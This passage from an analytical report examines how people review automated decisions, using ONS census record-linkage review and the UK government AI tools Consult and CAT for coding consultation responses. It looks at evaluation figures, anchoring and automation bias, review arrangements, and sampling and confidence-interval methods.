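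That is 9.8%, below the 10% that AbdElazim and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate, so they did not count it as evidence of automation bias. But with so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 21%. The test was also easy, because the suggestion was implausible for a teacher and participants had committed to their own answer before they saw it. A reviewer who sees a plausible link together with the system's verdict has less protection. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often reviewers accept wrong record links.

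Neither AbdElazim and colleagues nor Dharmawimala and colleagues compared reviewers who saw a match score with reviewers who did not. On balance, there is a good case for hiding the score, because the software has already used it to choose the pair for review and the reviewer can judge the fields more independently without it. Hiding the score would also remove useful information about how common a name is, but the screen can show that separately. If Cohen is rarer than Smith in the data, a shared surname of Cohen is stronger evidence of a match.

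Some tools could also display a reason for the proposed link. In Fellegi and Sunter's method, the software can list how much each field raised or lowered the score, so the reviewer can examine any field that counted against the link.

A language model can give the reason for a link in a sentence, which is quicker to read but can leave things out. For a false link between twins, it might write, "Surname, address and date of birth all agree." This would be true, but the reviewer might never look at the first names. The sentence may also not describe how the model reached its answer. If a team wants written reasons, each one should include the strongest evidence against the link, and the team should check whether reviewers catch fewer wrong links when they see the reasons.

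### Ordering the candidates

The ONS planned for its software to rank the candidates on each list. The ranking shows reviewers which candidates the software rated highest, even if the screen hides the scores. A reviewer who stops at the first plausible candidate may accept a false link near the top and miss the right record further down.

Ranking the candidates probably saves less time than it seems to. A reviewer can stop early only after finding a match, and the ONS expected about 31 in 32 lists to contain no match. Rejecting a list properly means considering every candidate, whatever their order, so much of the time saved would come from reviewers skimming the lower half of the list.

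In the July 2020 test, reviewers often re-sorted the same list several times, switching between name and date of birth depending on which details were available. This suggests that they wanted control over the order, but the test didn't compare different starting orders or measure accuracy by position. Using lists whose answers it already knows, a team could place the right record at different positions, leave it out of some lists, and see whether reviewers' mistakes depend on its position.

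### Masking personal data

Reviewers handle names, birth dates and addresses, but often don't need to read all of them. A *masked display* replaces identical fields with a tick and very different fields with a cross. If two values are similar, it may show only the characters that differ. For Paula and Paul Smith, the reviewer would see the extra "a", a tick for the surname and a note that the surname is common.

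Experiments suggest that masking part of the data does little harm to reviewers' accuracy, but masking all of it does more. The main early experiment, reported in *Balancing Privacy and Information Disclosure in Interactive Record Linkage with Visual Masking* (2018), had 104 participants. *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data* (2019) reports accuracy of 84.1% with full access to the data and 74.5% with everything masked. *An effective privacy enhanced interface to support record linkage decisions* (Kum, 2018) found no statistical difference in accuracy or time between full access and seeing about 30% of the data, though this doesn't rule out a small loss of accuracy.

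A later design starts with every value hidden and lets the reviewer click to reveal more. A meter shows how much each click adds to the privacy risk, and the team can set a limit. *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface* (Kum, Ragan and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which this design cut the privacy risk to 7.85% of its level under full disclosure, with little or no effect on decision quality or speed. The risk score depends on both how much is revealed and how many people share those details, so a common first name such as John adds less risk than a rare one.

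The approach was also workable on real health data. Kum, Ragan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-by-design*, had 12 reviewers use the click-to-reveal screen in two linkage projects. The reviewers confirmed 232 of the 303 pairs that the software had left uncertain in one project as matches, and 84 of 187 in the other. They needed only about 30% of the available identifying information, and they used first names and email addresses most. But the projects don't establish how accurate reviewers are when they work this way, because the reviewers' own consensus decided which links were right and there was no comparison group with unmasked data.

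Masking records on the reviewer's screen doesn't necessarily protect the underlying data. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* points out that in earlier masked systems the reviewing institution still receives the full records. In its own design, the data owners send only the details the reviewer needs and can refuse to release more for any record.

Masking also makes the reviewer more dependent on the software's comparison. If the software marks two addresses as different because of a comma, a reviewer who sees the full addresses can tell that the comma doesn't matter, but one who sees only a cross can't. A mask might replace "Catherine" and "Katy" with a cross, hiding names that a person would have recognised as a possible match. A team that masks its data should therefore let reviewers reveal any field that the software marks as different.

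## Organising the review of record links

The ONS review screens were part of a large operation that linked the 2021 Census of England and Wales to its coverage survey. Shipsey and Edwards set out the plan in May 2021, and in December 2022 the ONS published an account of what its staff had done and how accurate the links were. Between those dates, the ONS tightened its checks on the software and the reviewers.

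### Why linking errors distort the population estimate

The ONS carries out the coverage survey in a sample of areas soon after the census. If 90% of the people in the survey also appear in the census, the census probably reached about 90% of the population. This method is called *dual system estimation*. In its simplest form,

population = (people in the census × people in the survey) / people in both.

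Suppose the census lists 900 people in an area, the survey lists 500, and 450 people appear in both. The population estimate is 1,000. If reviewers miss five of the 450 links, the estimate rises to 1,011, and if they make five false links, it falls to 989. Each mistake shifts the estimate by more than two people because the survey reached only half the residents. The ONS also uses the sampled areas to correct the census elsewhere, so these errors affect estimates for other areas too. It therefore aimed for fewer than one false link in 1,000 and fewer than one missed link in 400.

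### From exact rules to candidate lists

The software began with a set of rules that the ONS calls *matchkeys*. Each rule lists the details on which two records must agree. The strictest requires the same full name, date of birth, sex and postcode. Looser rules allow for a misspelt name or a nickname, and one allows different addresses if several members of a household seem to have moved together. The final version had 35 rules for people. Three produced too many false links to be used automatically, so reviewers checked every pair those three found.

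Many linkage programs stop testing a record once a rule has matched it. The ONS ran every record through every rule, which exposed conflicting matches. If a census record matched one survey record under rule 1 and a different one under rule 15, reviewers had to decide whether the survey had recorded the same person twice or the software had linked records of two different people.

Fellegi and Sunter's method then scored pairs on forename, surname, date of birth and sex. The software mainly compared records with the same postcode, because over 98% of the matches in 2011 shared one. In a trial on the 2011 data, 288,067 pairs fell in the review band. The exact rules had already matched 221,430 of them, which left 66,637 for people to judge.

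In the live operation, reviewers judged every pair that scored above the threshold for a possible match, unless an exact rule had already matched it. This included pairs with very high scores, because a few of those were false matches. Shipsey and Edwards had planned to accept the highest-scoring pairs automatically.

Reviewers next looked at linked households that still contained unlinked people, and at unlinked households that shared at least one linked person. The ONS deliberately made its rules for linking households looser than its rules for linking people. A wrong household link would almost always leave somebody unlinked, so the household would go to a reviewer, who could break the link. This saved work but relied on the reviewer to notice the mistake. In an April 2021 rehearsal, checkers found one wrong link among 800 households of the first kind and eight among 400 of the second.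 The ONS thought both error rates might be overestimates, because there had been some confusion about how to treat small differences between addresses.

Each survey record that was still unlinked had a list of 15 candidate census records. Two models, one based on Fellegi and Sunter's method and the other on many decision trees, alternately added their best remaining candidates to the list. The combined lists contained more of the true matches than either model's own top 15. They could include census records that were already linked, so reviewers could still find duplicates.

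At the earlier stages, a reviewer who rejected a true match did no lasting harm, because the record went on to the next stage. A wrong rejection at the candidate list stage was final, and the ONS then treated the person as missed by the census.

### Staff and rules

The ONS employed 50 people for the review, including nine experts and four supervisors. Shipsey and Edwards expected the software to make most of the links and the reviewers to make most of the mistakes. They explain that the work needs great concentration but is very repetitive. Reviewers also get the hardest pairs, because the ONS would have automated any fixed rule that could settle them. A higher error rate therefore doesn't mean that reviewers judge worse than the software would on the same pairs.

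The plan included several safeguards:

- Reviewers completed a training programme that the ONS had tried out in rehearsals.
- Besides sending difficult cases to an expert, they could report a record that didn't belong in the data, such as one for a pet, and an expert would verify the report.
- An undo button and a "return to previous" button let them correct a slip of the mouse, provided they noticed it straight away.
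- Experts would re-check about 10% of decisions, correct mistakes and arrange more training where necessary.
- Experts would check more of a new reviewer's decisions until they were satisfied with that person's accuracy.

### A day with five reviewers

The all-day test in July 2020 that exposed the faults in the screens also examined speed, breaks and training. The five reviewers completed between 17.7 and 53.7 clusters an hour, where a cluster is a set of records that needs one decision. Much of the difference probably came from the task, since the fastest reviewer was comparing individual records and the slowest was working through candidate lists. Every reviewer who worked on the lists averaged about 18 an hour. On household review, one person completed 30.5 an hour and another, who had misunderstood the screen, completed 21.2.

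The fastest reviewer also sent fewer cases to experts than the other reviewers did, and wrote little about the ones they sent. This could be a sign of skill or carelessness, and the researchers wanted accuracy data before judging.

Most reviewers needed 10 to 30 minutes in the morning to get into a rhythm. They typically slowed down slightly just after lunch, and some said they were tired. Later in the afternoon, some sped up and others slowed down.

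Training was a clearer problem. Because the system was delayed, the training took place weeks before the test, and some reviewers had forgotten parts of it. Several never opened the written guidance because they felt too busy. The training was over Skype, and reviewers said they would have felt more confident asking questions face to face. Some sent the same query to an expert several times in a day instead of asking directly. The researchers recommended short morning refreshers, practice sessions with an expert watching, a list of common questions that staff update daily, and an open call or an expert "buddy" for difficult cases.

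The test also compared two break schedules. Some reviewers chose their own breaks, while others had a 15-minute break every hour and 45 minutes for lunch. Those on the fixed schedule felt the first break came too soon, but they were glad of the afternoon one. The researchers recommended letting people choose or, failing that, a break every 90 minutes in the morning, 45 to 60 minutes for lunch, and a break every 60 minutes in the afternoon. They thought 10 minutes was enough for the short breaks.

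Reviewers on the fixed schedule averaged 36.1 clusters an hour and the others averaged 19.5. The reviewer who reached 53.7 must have been on the fixed schedule, because nobody worked slowly enough to bring that person's group down to 19.5. The gap may therefore come entirely from the mix of tasks rather than from the fixed breaks.

The test can't show which break pattern works best, because its five participants were spread across three tasks and two schedules. It also had no accuracy data, although Shipsey and Edwards cite it as research on how long reviewers can work before their accuracy declines. It provides better support for the advice on training, because the observers could see people misusing the system.

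### What the ONS achieved

The live operation involved more checking than planned. The ONS found many of the decisions subjective, because information was missing or names were common. It therefore had every pair reviewed twice, and a third time if the first two decisions conflicted. It reports that this "best of three" rule improved quality, but gives no figure for the improvement.

Experts also re-checked about 15% of the links that reviewers made. The ONS's wording suggests that this check covered only accepted links. If so, it could remove false links but could not recover true matches that reviewers had wrongly rejected.

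The team finished within four weeks of receiving the final data. The ONS estimates that precision and recall for links between people were both 99.96%, which exceeded its targets. A separate comparison, which used NHS numbers to link a small group of people chosen by date of birth, produced 5,528 links. The main operation had missed three of them.

| How the link was made | Links | Estimated false links | Share false |
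|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 425,859 | 21 | 0.005% |
| By reviewers | 22,527 | 146 | 0.65% |

Reviewers made 5% of the links but about 87% of the false links, much as Shipsey and Edwards had expected. The 87% is a rough estimate because the figure for automatic links is based on a single false link in a sample of 20,000.

The review was still well worth doing. Without the reviewers' links, the simple formula for dual system estimation would have given a population estimate about 5% too high. In *2021 Census to Census Coverage Survey Matching Results*, Tomlin and Rutherford (2022) estimate that the census reached 97% of the population, so the error would have been larger than the undercount that the survey was meant to measure. The reviewers' 146 false links lowered the estimate by only about 0.03%.

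Reviewers also made a larger share of their links in areas where people are hard to count, so relying on the software alone would probably have inflated the estimates most in those areas. The ONS saw similar patterns in the reviewers' links for other characteristics, such as ethnicity.

### Single review, double review and escalation

The US Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C4* sets requirements for linking records, including clerical linking. Teams must train their clerks, monitor the accuracy of the links and correct any problems. The standard suggests, as examples, a practice database, guidelines for referring difficult cases, an acceptable error rate and regular sampling of clerks' work. Each team decides how many people should judge a link.

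We can estimate the work that decision requires using the invented review band of 10,000 links, of which 2,000 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong links and reject 5% of the right ones. We assume that everyone, including the experts, handles 40 links an hour, that reviewers make their mistakes independently, and that experts are always right.

| Arrangement | Hours | Wrong links accepted | Right links lost |
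|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 250 | 800 | 400 |
| One reviewer, and an expert re-checks a random 10% | 275 | 720 | 360 |
| One reviewer, who sends the most doubtful 10% to an expert | 275 | 533 | 267 |
| Two reviewers, and a third reviewer settles disagreements | 543 | 704 | 58 |
| Two reviewers, and an expert settles disagreements | 543 | 320 | 20 |

Two reviewers take a combined 500 hours to check the links. They disagree on 1,720, which take another 43 hours to settle. Adding a third ordinary reviewer keeps most of the right links that a single reviewer would have rejected, but removes few additional wrong ones. If each person catches 60% of wrong links, a majority of three catches only 65%. If each caught fewer than half, a majority would catch fewer than one person would. An expert adjudicator removes more wrong links, because a wrong link is then kept only if both reviewers accept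 it.

Sending doubtful cases to an expert, or *escalation*, is much cheaper. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the doubtful 10% contains a third of the reviewer's mistakes, so the benefit depends on reviewers recognising when they might be wrong. This may be a problem, because observers of the July 2020 test thought that people comparing individual records sent too few cases to experts.

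A random re-check corrects few mistakes directly, but it covers links that reviewers were wrongly confident about. It can also identify reviewers who need more training. The ONS used escalation, random re-checks and the best-of-three rule together.

The time needed for double review depends on how often reviewers disagree. In *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy*, Boyd, Guiver and colleagues had seven people with varying experience judge the same sample of artificial record pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.601, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If half the pairs were matches, two reviewers would have disagreed on about one pair in five. At that rate, double review of 10,000 links would produce about 2,000 disagreements and take 550 hours.

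Boyd and colleagues describe the seven reviewers' estimates of precision and recall as very consistent. Reviewers can agree on how many links are wrong and still disagree about which ones, so similar estimates are not enough to justify having only one person review each link. The reviewers could also see the match scores, which may have made their decisions more alike.

The table probably overstates the gains from double review, because two people looking at the same misleading records may make the same mistake. A second reviewer also can't supply a missing date of birth. Another form of escalation is to collect new evidence, as the US did in its 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey, the American equivalent of the ONS coverage survey. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Operational Assessment* explains that clerks matched people both before and after follow-up interviews. An interview costs far more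 than a second opinion, but it can provide information missing from the existing records that is needed to settle a case.

Any of these arrangements can fail if staff skip the checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Should Address Challenges from the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025) found that the survey's methods were consistent with federal and bureau standards. But the Census Bureau reviewed fewer areas than planned during quality control of the clerical matching, and did not always review flagged cases. The Inspector General recommended procedures to ensure that analysts review flagged cases and record that they have done so.

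### When there are too many pairs to review

Some linkage projects produce too many pairs for people to review each one even once. The ONS also had to compare the 2021 Census with itself to find out how many people it had counted twice. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census to census matching strategy 2021* (2022) reports that 930,353 candidate pairs remained after the team rejected the low-scoring ones. Reviewing each pair once, at 40 an hour, would take about 23,300 hours, or 13 weeks for a team of 50 working 35 hours a week without breaks. The best-of-three rule would at least double that. The ONS instead linked samples of census records to the full census and used the results to estimate the number of duplicates.

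The ONS (2023) again limited the review when it linked the combined census and survey records to the Demographic Index, a list of people that it builds from administrative data. After the automatic linkage, it selected half of the survey postcodes and concentrated its clerical review there. This made missed links much less likely in those postcodes, while links elsewhere presumably depended mainly on the software. If the selected half is representative, the number of links that reviewers added there also indicates how many the software missed in the other half.

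## Reviewing AI links between consultation responses and themes

The ONS reviewers decided whether two records belonged to the same person, and nobody disputed what that meant. Officials who review theme links must also decide which themes go on the list, because a model can assign only listed themes. Two UK government tools divide this work between models and people in similar ways. Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *innovation and prototyping*. The Government Digital Service plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The Department for Transport has used its own Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) on about 200,000 responses.

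### From raw responses to a count of themes

DSIT and the Department for Transport have each published the steps that their tools follow:

| Step | Consult | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A model adds background to each question and labels each response as for or against the proposal | Officials supply the background and details of the question |
| Find themes | A model lists the themes in batches of responses, grouped by those labels | Several model runs list themes independently, each with the responses in a different random order |
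| Condense | A model merges similar themes and rewrites them in neutral language | A model merges similar themes and explains each decision |
| Approve | Officials read the list with example responses and ask for changes | Officials read a random sample of responses and edit the list, with a reason for each theme |
| Assign | A model assigns themes to every response and gives its reasons | Several models vote on every theme for every response, and the majority decides |
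| Check | Reviewers correct the tick boxes | Optional |

CAT shuffles the responses because their position in a long prompt can affect how a model treats them. It also looks for "golden insights", points only a few people make but that could matter for policy. Officials review these alongside the main themes.

### Approving the list

In the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, officials revised the list of themes over several rounds. They split one theme about all protected characteristics, such as age and race, into a separate theme for each characteristic. They also found that three example responses were too few to judge a theme by, so the Consult team gave them ten. Makinson and colleagues report that each round was as hard as the last, and that officials felt the list had to be perfect because they couldn't change it after approval.

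The list of themes still had gaps. When reviewers later checked the assignments, they used "Other" 793 times, on about 14% of responses. Some of these were mistakes or a way to record general opposition, but others recorded points that the list didn't cover. In hindsight, the reviewers thought that Consult's longer draft list had included most of these points. Either the tool's final condensing step or the officials' editing had removed them. The reviewers advised other departments to trust the first list more and change it less.

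Consult used the label "Other" only 47 times. About a third of the times reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No reason given". So the model rarely flagged responses that made a point missing from the list of themes, and officials who read only the final counts would not have noticed those points.

### What reviewers changed in Consult's assignments

In all three of Consult's large evaluations, reviewers saw its proposals before they decided:

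| Consultation | Responses left unchanged | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water sector | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish consultation had about 2,000 responses and the water consultation more than 50,000. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, in the water evaluation, Consult matched at least one of two groups of experts on almost 83% of responses, while the groups matched each other on 55%.

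That comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to match. A fairer figure is the share of responses that reviewers left unchanged, which *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's page of evaluation summaries, gives as 64% to 69%. If 64% and 69% are the results for the two groups, both groups left Consult's themes unchanged on about 50% of responses (64 + 69 − 83). The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so they made the same correction on only about 5%. Both groups changed the themes on about 17% of responses, so they agreed on the correction in less than a third of those cases.

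Even the fairer figure doesn't show that Consult matches human quality. Suppose two reviewers each leave 70% of Consult's proposals unchanged, independently of each other, and rarely make the same correction. Consult will match each reviewer on 70% of responses, but the reviewers will match each other on only about 49%. This would happen whether the reviewers were careful experts or people who skipped most of the responses. When reviewers start from the tool's answers, their final answers tend to match the tool's more often than each other's.

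Another problem with the disability benefits evaluation is that better themes could account for some of the difference between 0.71 and 0.82. The Incubator for AI measured agreement between reviewers before policy experts gave more feedback on the themes, and measured Consult's agreement with reviewers afterwards, on another 70,738 responses.

Scores on responses from an outside campaign suggest how large such effects can be. In the double review, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the later single review of answers to the same campaign questions, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluators treat this as an improvement in Consult's performance but don't explain it. The low early scores still show that reviewers who see a proposal sometimes change much of it.

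DSIT describes an earlier test with a more independent standard. Two policy advisers and Consult each assigned themes to 200 responses for each of three questions, and a senior adviser's themes counted as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made none. DSIT doesn't say whether any of the three advisers had seen Consult's answers.

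### Twenty-three seconds per response

The median review in the Scottish evaluation took 23 seconds. Makinson and colleagues timed each review from when the reviewer first saw one response to when they first saw the next. A few long breaks would inflate individual times but barely change the median.

Reviewers plausibly had time to read the responses. In reviews that took 20 to 30 seconds, the responses averaged 48 words. Reading one takes 12 seconds at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, which leaves roughly 8 to 18 seconds to compare it with a list of 10 to 18 themes. A reviewer who knows the list well could do that, but would have little time to reconsider a doubtful case.

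Reviewers also spent longer on longer responses and on those whose themes they changed, which the evaluators take as a sign of care. But a longer text takes more time even to skim, and changing tick boxes takes time too, so the timings don't show whether a reviewer would have noticed a wrong theme.

The fastest reviews in the disability benefits evaluation are harder to explain. The median review there took 19 seconds. Reviews of under five seconds covered responses averaging 14 words, which would take most of that time to read, yet reviewers changed an average of 0.40 themes per response. In Scotland, reviewers changed an average of 0.07 themes in reviews this fast. Some reviewers may have recognised repeated answers, or gone back to responses they had already opened, which this method of timing would miss.

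The UK government reports that experts needed only 22 hours to check the results of the water consultation. At 20 seconds each, that is enough for about 4,000 reviews, so they can't have checked most of the 50,000 responses individually. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* describes the comparison with human reviewers as covering a sample.

### The Department for Transport's blind and open tests

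The Department for Transport's blind and open tests covered the list of themes as well as the assignments:

| | Blind | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **List of themes** | | |
| Questions | 11 | 32 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Assignment of themes** | | |
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

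In the blind test of the list, CAT found about 124 of the 165 themes that people had written. A language model judged whether a CAT theme and a human theme meant the same thing, and it had scored only about 0.8 against human judgements. In the open test, a theme counted as missed only if reviewers added it to CAT's list. Reviewers added no main themes for the 12 questions from two of the consultations, so recall for those questions was 1.00.

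Some of those perfect scores are more trustworthy than others. In the consultation on net zero ports, the team reviewed all of the responses, about 34 per question. The driving test consultation had about 25,600 per question, so reviewers could read only a small sample and might easily have missed a gap in the list.

The themes in the two tests of assignments also came from different sources. People had written the themes used in the blind test, whereas CAT had proposed most of those used in the open test and officials had approved them.

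### What could explain the gap

Recall for assignments was nearly the same in the two tests, but precision rose from 0.71 in the blind test to 0.96 in the open test. In the blind test, the human coders had not chosen about 29% of the themes that CAT assigned to an average response, whereas reviewers in the open test rejected only about 4%. Any explanation of the gap must therefore account for the extra themes that CAT assigns.

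*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, would produce this pattern. A reviewer who sees a ticked box may leave it ticked unless it is clearly wrong. Consult's reviewers added themes two to three times as often as they removed them, which fits this explanation. But Consult may also assign too few themes.

Oversights by the blind coders could also produce it, as could reasonable deference on debatable themes. In one of the blind datasets, coders had to keep about 22 themes per question in mind, so they could easily miss a passing mention of one.

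The coders and themes differed as well. Crowd-workers coded eight of the 11 blind questions, and a theme counted only if at least two of three workers chose it. That rule removes many debatable themes, which then count against CAT when it assigns them. On the three questions that the department's researchers coded, CAT's F1 score averaged 0.82, so differences in coders or questions may explain more than a third of the gap. CAT may also assign themes more accurately when a model wrote them. Later improvements to the software probably explain little of the gap, because CAT scored 0.94 in its first live pilot, a transport survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine.

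Two questions coded by professional researchers offer the closest to a direct comparison between coding blind and amending CAT's assignments. On a question from a call for ideas about national transport strategy, which was coded without seeing CAT's assignments, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.77 between two researchers and 0.60 between CAT and a researcher. On the Kharkiv survey question, where the researcher amended CAT's assignments, kappa was 0.75 between researchers and 0.92 between CAT and a researcher. The samples had only 50 responses each, but the result is what one would expect if seeing the proposal raises agreement.

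Reviewing another person's work may have a similar effect. For two other transport strategy questions, each researcher coded one and then reviewed 10% of the other's coding, and their agreement was 0.99. The department doesn't state whether this was kappa or the raw share of matching decisions. Separate coding had a kappa of 0.77 and a raw share of 0.97, so agreement was far higher with review if the 0.99 is kappa, but only slightly higher if it is the raw share.

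The blind test also gives good evidence for CAT. On all eight questions that crowd-workers coded, CAT agreed with the individual workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. Nobody had seen CAT's answers, so anchoring can't explain this. CAT seems at least as consistent as a trained crowd-worker, but it came out worse in the one direct blind comparison with professional researchers.

To separate the explanations, a department could randomly assign reviewers to blind or open review of the same responses, using the same list of themes. Any difference in CAT's score would then come from seeing the proposal. If scores vary between responses as much as they did for Consult, fewer than 100 responses in each group would be enough to detect a gap of 0.18, but detecting a gap of 0.05 would take several hundred.

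The experiment would still need to distinguish anchoring from reasonable agreement. Experts could judge each theme that open reviewers kept and blind coders left out, without knowing who had assigned it. If the experts accept most of these themes, the blind coders overlooked them, but if they reject most, the open reviewers approved mistakes. Where the experts disagree about a theme, it is debatable and neither group was wrong.

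### How many responses to read

Officials who approve CAT's list need to read enough responses to notice if a main theme is missing. The Department for Transport built a calculator to estimate how many that is. The department simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, drew a random sample of responses from each, and recorded whether the sample contained at least 95% of the true themes. A statistical model fitted to the results estimates how many responses officials need to read for a 95% chance of reaching that threshold.

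For a question with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, the calculator recommends reading 120 responses. It assumes that every theme appears in at least 5% of responses and that no response contains more than five themes. At the average speed officials reported, reading the sample and reviewing the themes takes a little over three hours.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If a share *p* of responses raises a theme, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* random responses is

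1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5% and *n* at 120, this is 99.8%. An official needs to read about 111 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing all 15 themes, assuming that the themes occur independently.

The answer depends heavily on the 5% assumption, as the department acknowledges. If the themes appear in only 1% of responses, the official needs to read about 560. A sample of 120 has a 30% chance of missing a theme that appears in 1% of responses, and an 89% chance of missing a view held by one person in 1,000.

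Readers may also miss a theme that appears in the sample. If they recognise a new theme only half the time it comes up, they need about 220 responses rather than 111. The calculator's definition of success is slightly loose for long lists, since finding 19 of 20 themes counts as finding them all.

The department treats the recommended number as a starting point. Officials who find themes that CAT missed should keep reviewing responses until they stop finding new themes. The department calls this Bayesian updating, but there is no formula for the update, and officials decide when to stop.

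### What the confidence intervals leave out

CAT reports the share of responses that raise each theme, with a 95% confidence interval. It calculates the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new set of responses at random from the analysed data, allowing repeats, and recalculating each theme's share. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

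The Department for Transport explains that this interval measures sampling uncertainty, or how much the share would change with a different but comparable set of responses. But CAT analyses every response, so for a reader who wants to know what the respondents wrote, the main uncertainty is whether CAT assigned the themes correctly. The interval doesn't account for errors in those assignments, because every round reuses them.

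The difference can be large in a big consultation. Suppose human coders would find a theme in 20% of 25,600 responses, but CAT assigns it too often and reports 25%. The interval would run from about 24.5% to 25.5% and exclude the human figure. An error of this size is realistic because, with the average precision and recall from the blind test, CAT would assign about a quarter more themes than the human coders did. More responses would narrow the interval without making it more accurate.

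The department had hoped to use the model's probabilities to show which assignments were doubtful. In its tests, the model gave every assignment a probability close to 1, including those that reviewers thought wrong. CAT therefore has no equivalent of the match score for selecting a review band. The department suggests that disagreement among CAT's voting models could be used instead, but it has not yet tested this.

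### Whether to check the assignments

The Department for Transport gives the limits of consultation data as one reason for making formal review of the assignments optional. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share who raise a theme doesn't measure public opinion, and a common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision. The department advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage, and such a statement can still be true when many assignments are wrong.

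The time required also supports this conclusion, since checking 200,000 assignments at 20 seconds each would take about 1,100 hours. A mistake in the list of themes also does more damage than a wrong assignment, because no model can assign a theme that isn't on the list.

The department's argument depends on stable rankings, and the rankings are mostly stable. In the disability benefits evaluation, only four of 140 themes moved more than two places after review, and none moved more than three. But the evaluators left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. The Scottish evaluation included rarer themes, and on four of its six questions one theme moved four or five places. On one question, the correlation between CAT's rankings and those of blind coders was only 0.51, because most of the themes were almost equally common.

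An invented example shows why a sound ranking can hide bad data on rare views. Suppose 10,000 people respond, and the tool finds 90% of the true links for each theme but also assigns it to 1% of the people who didn't raise it:

| Theme | People who raised it | Tool's count | Wrong links in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4,000 | 3,660 | 60 (2%) |
| Less common | 1,000 | 990 | 90 (9%) |
| Rare | 100 | 189 | 99 (52%) |

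The ranking is correct, but more than half of the responses under the rare theme don't belong there. An official who opens a few of them might decide the theme is meaningless and drop it.

CAT's golden insights are meant to protect rare views, but the evaluation provides little evidence on how well they work. Reviewers in the open test kept most of these insights, but the sample of responses they read would rarely have revealed a missing one. In the driving test consultation, researchers checked assignments only for the main themes.

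Neither tool showed a clear bias against the groups the evaluators could study. Consult's F1 score was 0.82 both for people with a disability and for those without. CAT's scores differed by less than three percentage points between ethnic groups and were slightly higher for some minorities. But CAT's test used paid online participants, including only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven without formal qualifications. It therefore can't show whether the tool is less accurate for the people who find it hardest to respond in writing.

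Some departments will need to read far more than a sample of responses. DSIT notes legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider all responses. *Insights* reports that when DSIT used Consult's software on a call for evidence with 800 responses, staff still had to read every one to write the full report.

The department's conclusion is therefore a sound argument against checking every assignment, but a weaker one for making all checking optional. After the disability benefits consultation closed, the Incubator for AI had a reviewer check 200 responses for each question, partly because officials had approved the themes before all the responses arrived. At the median speed, this takes about an hour per question. Such a check would show if the tool assigns a common theme too often, and in the Scottish consultation one theme accounted for more than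 half of the removals on one question.

A random sample of 200 responses would include only about two from people who raised a theme that 1% of respondents mentioned, so rare themes need a different check. In the invented example, a reviewer could read all 189 responses under the rare theme in about 70 minutes, at 23 seconds each, and remove the wrong ones. The theme would still leave out the ten people whose responses the tool had missed.

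## How over-reliance on the system weakens the check

Over-reliance on the system could explain part of the gap between the Department for Transport's blind and open test scores, but the scores don't measure how often it happened. Experiments on other tasks give a better idea of when people rely on a system too much or too little.

### Why reviewers accept wrong links

One reason reviewers over-rely on the system is that accepting a proposal takes less effort than comparing two records field by field. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) summarises the research for lawyers. Early work linked automation bias to multitasking, but later experiments also found it in people doing a single task, especially when the output was complicated to verify. Work that demands too little attention may have the same effect. Clerical review can mix hard pairs with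 long runs of obvious ones, so reviewers could face both conditions on the same day.

Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who is trying hard. Someone who sees a theme already ticked may find a sentence that roughly fits it and stop looking.

Reviewers also learn how far to trust a system. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid before they had used it, but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it. A long run of correct proposals could plausibly build undeserved trust too.

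The rarity of errors affects even a reviewer who has no opinion of the system. If only one proposed link in 50 is wrong, different postcodes on the two records are more likely to mean that someone has moved house than that the link is false.

Disagreeing with the system can also take more work than agreeing with it. Accepting a link may take one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a reason or answering a supervisor's questions. However, Kazim and Tomlinson report that people may examine a system's output more closely when a missed problem would be serious.

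### Missing an error or being ready to accept it

A reviewer may accept a wrong link because nothing looked suspicious, or may accept it despite having doubts. *Signal detection theory* has separate measures for these two cases. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard version of the theory, which applies to link review.

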